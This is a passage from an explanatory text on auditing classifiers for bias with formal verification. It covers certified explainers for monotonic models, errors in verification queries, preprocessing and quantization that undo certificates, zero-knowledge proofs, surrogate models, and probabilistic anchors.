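Researchers can also prove that an explainer is correct. In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, Hurault and Marques-Silva did this for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the class. They proved the algorithms correct in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument, and extracted the working program from the proofs.

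Explaining a monotonic classifier doesn't require a solver. To test whether some features can be left free, the explainer runs the classifier once with those features at their lowest values and once with them at their highest, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes. If both runs give the same class, every input in between gets that class too. The college's original rule is monotonic, since each of the four features can only help an applicant. When M and R are free, Lisa is admitted in both runs. When E is free as well, the lower run is Nancy's application, which the college denies, so the explainer keeps E in the explanation.

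Users still have to trust Coq and the compiler that turns the extracted program into machine code, and they have to trust the claim that the classifier is monotonic. If a lender's model approved applicants aged 20 and 80 but refused those aged 50, the two runs would agree and the explainer would wrongly free age. Hurault and Marques-Silva extended the proofs to a somewhat larger family, which they call stable classifiers, but general neural networks are outside it. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) covers listing many explanations, again for monotonic classifiers.

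A checked proof that the final set of features is sufficient is enough to clear a neural network's decision, whatever program found the set. A certified explainer is more useful when someone relies on the reason being minimal.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker can't detect a mistake in the auditor's query. In the competition's format, a query describes a counterexample, and the verifier returns "proved" if no input fits the description. If a mistake makes the description impossible to satisfy, the verifier will return "proved" for every model, however biased. Subtler mistakes can also let a biased model pass. If a lender records sex as 1 or 2, but the query allows only values from 0 to 1, the verifier never compares men with women.

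The standard language for these queries used to make such mistakes more likely. Ladner and colleagues report that its first version had no precise grammar, so each tool interpreted it slightly differently. It also could not express a property of two runs of the same network, which the search for biased pairs requires. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can describe several networks at once, but it still can't check whether a query matches the way a lender codes sex.

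Auditors can catch many of these errors by running the same query on a model they know is biased, such as one that returns the forbidden feature as its output. If the verifier certifies that model as independent of the feature, the query is wrong.

### The model that actually runs

A certificate for a model may not cover the software around it. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone with an income above 50,000 and never receives the applicant's sex. If an applicant leaves income blank, software that runs before the model fills in the average for that person's sex, which is 52,000 for men and 44,000 for women. The certificate for the model is correct, but two applicants who leave income blank and differ only in sex get different decisions. To certify the whole system, the verifier would have to handle the earlier software too, so it is usually easier to withhold the forbidden feature from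 that software.

A certificate may also no longer hold after the model changes. Retraining and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to make the model faster, both produce a new classifier that needs a new certificate. For example, suppose a lender's model gives applicants 7.4 points for a stable job and 1 point for being a man, and approves scores above 7.25. It approves every applicant with a stable job and nobody else, so it ignores sex. If the developer rounds the weights to whole numbers, a woman with a stable job scores 7 and is refused, while a man with a stable job scores 8 and is approved.

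Cryptography can help an outsider confirm that the audited model is the one in use. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. In practice, nobody can find different weights with the same code. The auditor certifies the model that matches the code. The lender can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each decision, which shows that the certified model produces that decision for that application but doesn't reveal the weights.

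Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the model. The methods work with whole numbers, so the lender typically has to quantize the network, and the auditor should certify the quantized version. The applicant has to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it. The applicant also has to know that the lender used the real application data and followed the model's output. Software that fills in missing incomes can still introduce bias if the proof doesn't cover it.

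### Reasons from simpler models or for most inputs

When a model is too large to verify, an auditor might train a simpler one to imitate it and explain that instead. For example, the surrogate "admit everyone with good grades" agrees with the college's original rule on 15 of the 16 inputs, all except Nancy's. A verifier can easily prove that the surrogate ignores sex and hometown, but this doesn't prove that the original rule ignores them.

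A surrogate that ignores the forbidden features must be wrong about at least one input in any biased pair, because it treats both inputs the same while the original model gives them different decisions. High average agreement between the two models doesn't rule out bias, because the biased decisions may be exactly where they disagree. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) notes more generally that it is "unclear how rigorous" explanations of a surrogate are for the original model.

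A simpler network can support a certificate if someone proves how it relates to the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) divides the proof into two parts. The first shows that the simpler network over-approximates the original, so any violation in the original would also appear in the simpler one. The second shows that the simpler network has no violation.

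Explanations based on samples of a model's behavior have the same weakness as those based on surrogates. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) builds on methods that explain such samples, but the reasons they give can fail outside the sample, as the platypus example showed.

Anchors, described earlier, relax the guarantee itself. A set S qualifies if the decision stays the same for a large enough share δ of the inputs that match it:

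Pr(κ(x) = κ(v) given x_S = v_S) ≥ δ.

Under the college's original rule, seven of the eight possible applicants with good grades get in. With δ at 85 percent, {G} is therefore an acceptable reason for Scott's admission, and it contains no forbidden feature. Yet his admission is biased, because the one who is rejected, Nancy, differs from him only in sex.

A high probability proves that the decision never changes only when there are too few combinations for even one exception. If the auditor fixes all the permitted features and weights N combinations of the forbidden ones equally, all N decisions must agree when the share of matching decisions is above 1 − 1/N. For a forbidden feature with two values, anything above 50 percent is enough. For the 600 combinations of gender, ethnic group and age in an earlier example, the share has to be above 99.83 percent. For a watermark of several hundred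 pixels, it would have to be so close to 100 percent that no realistic number of samples could establish it.
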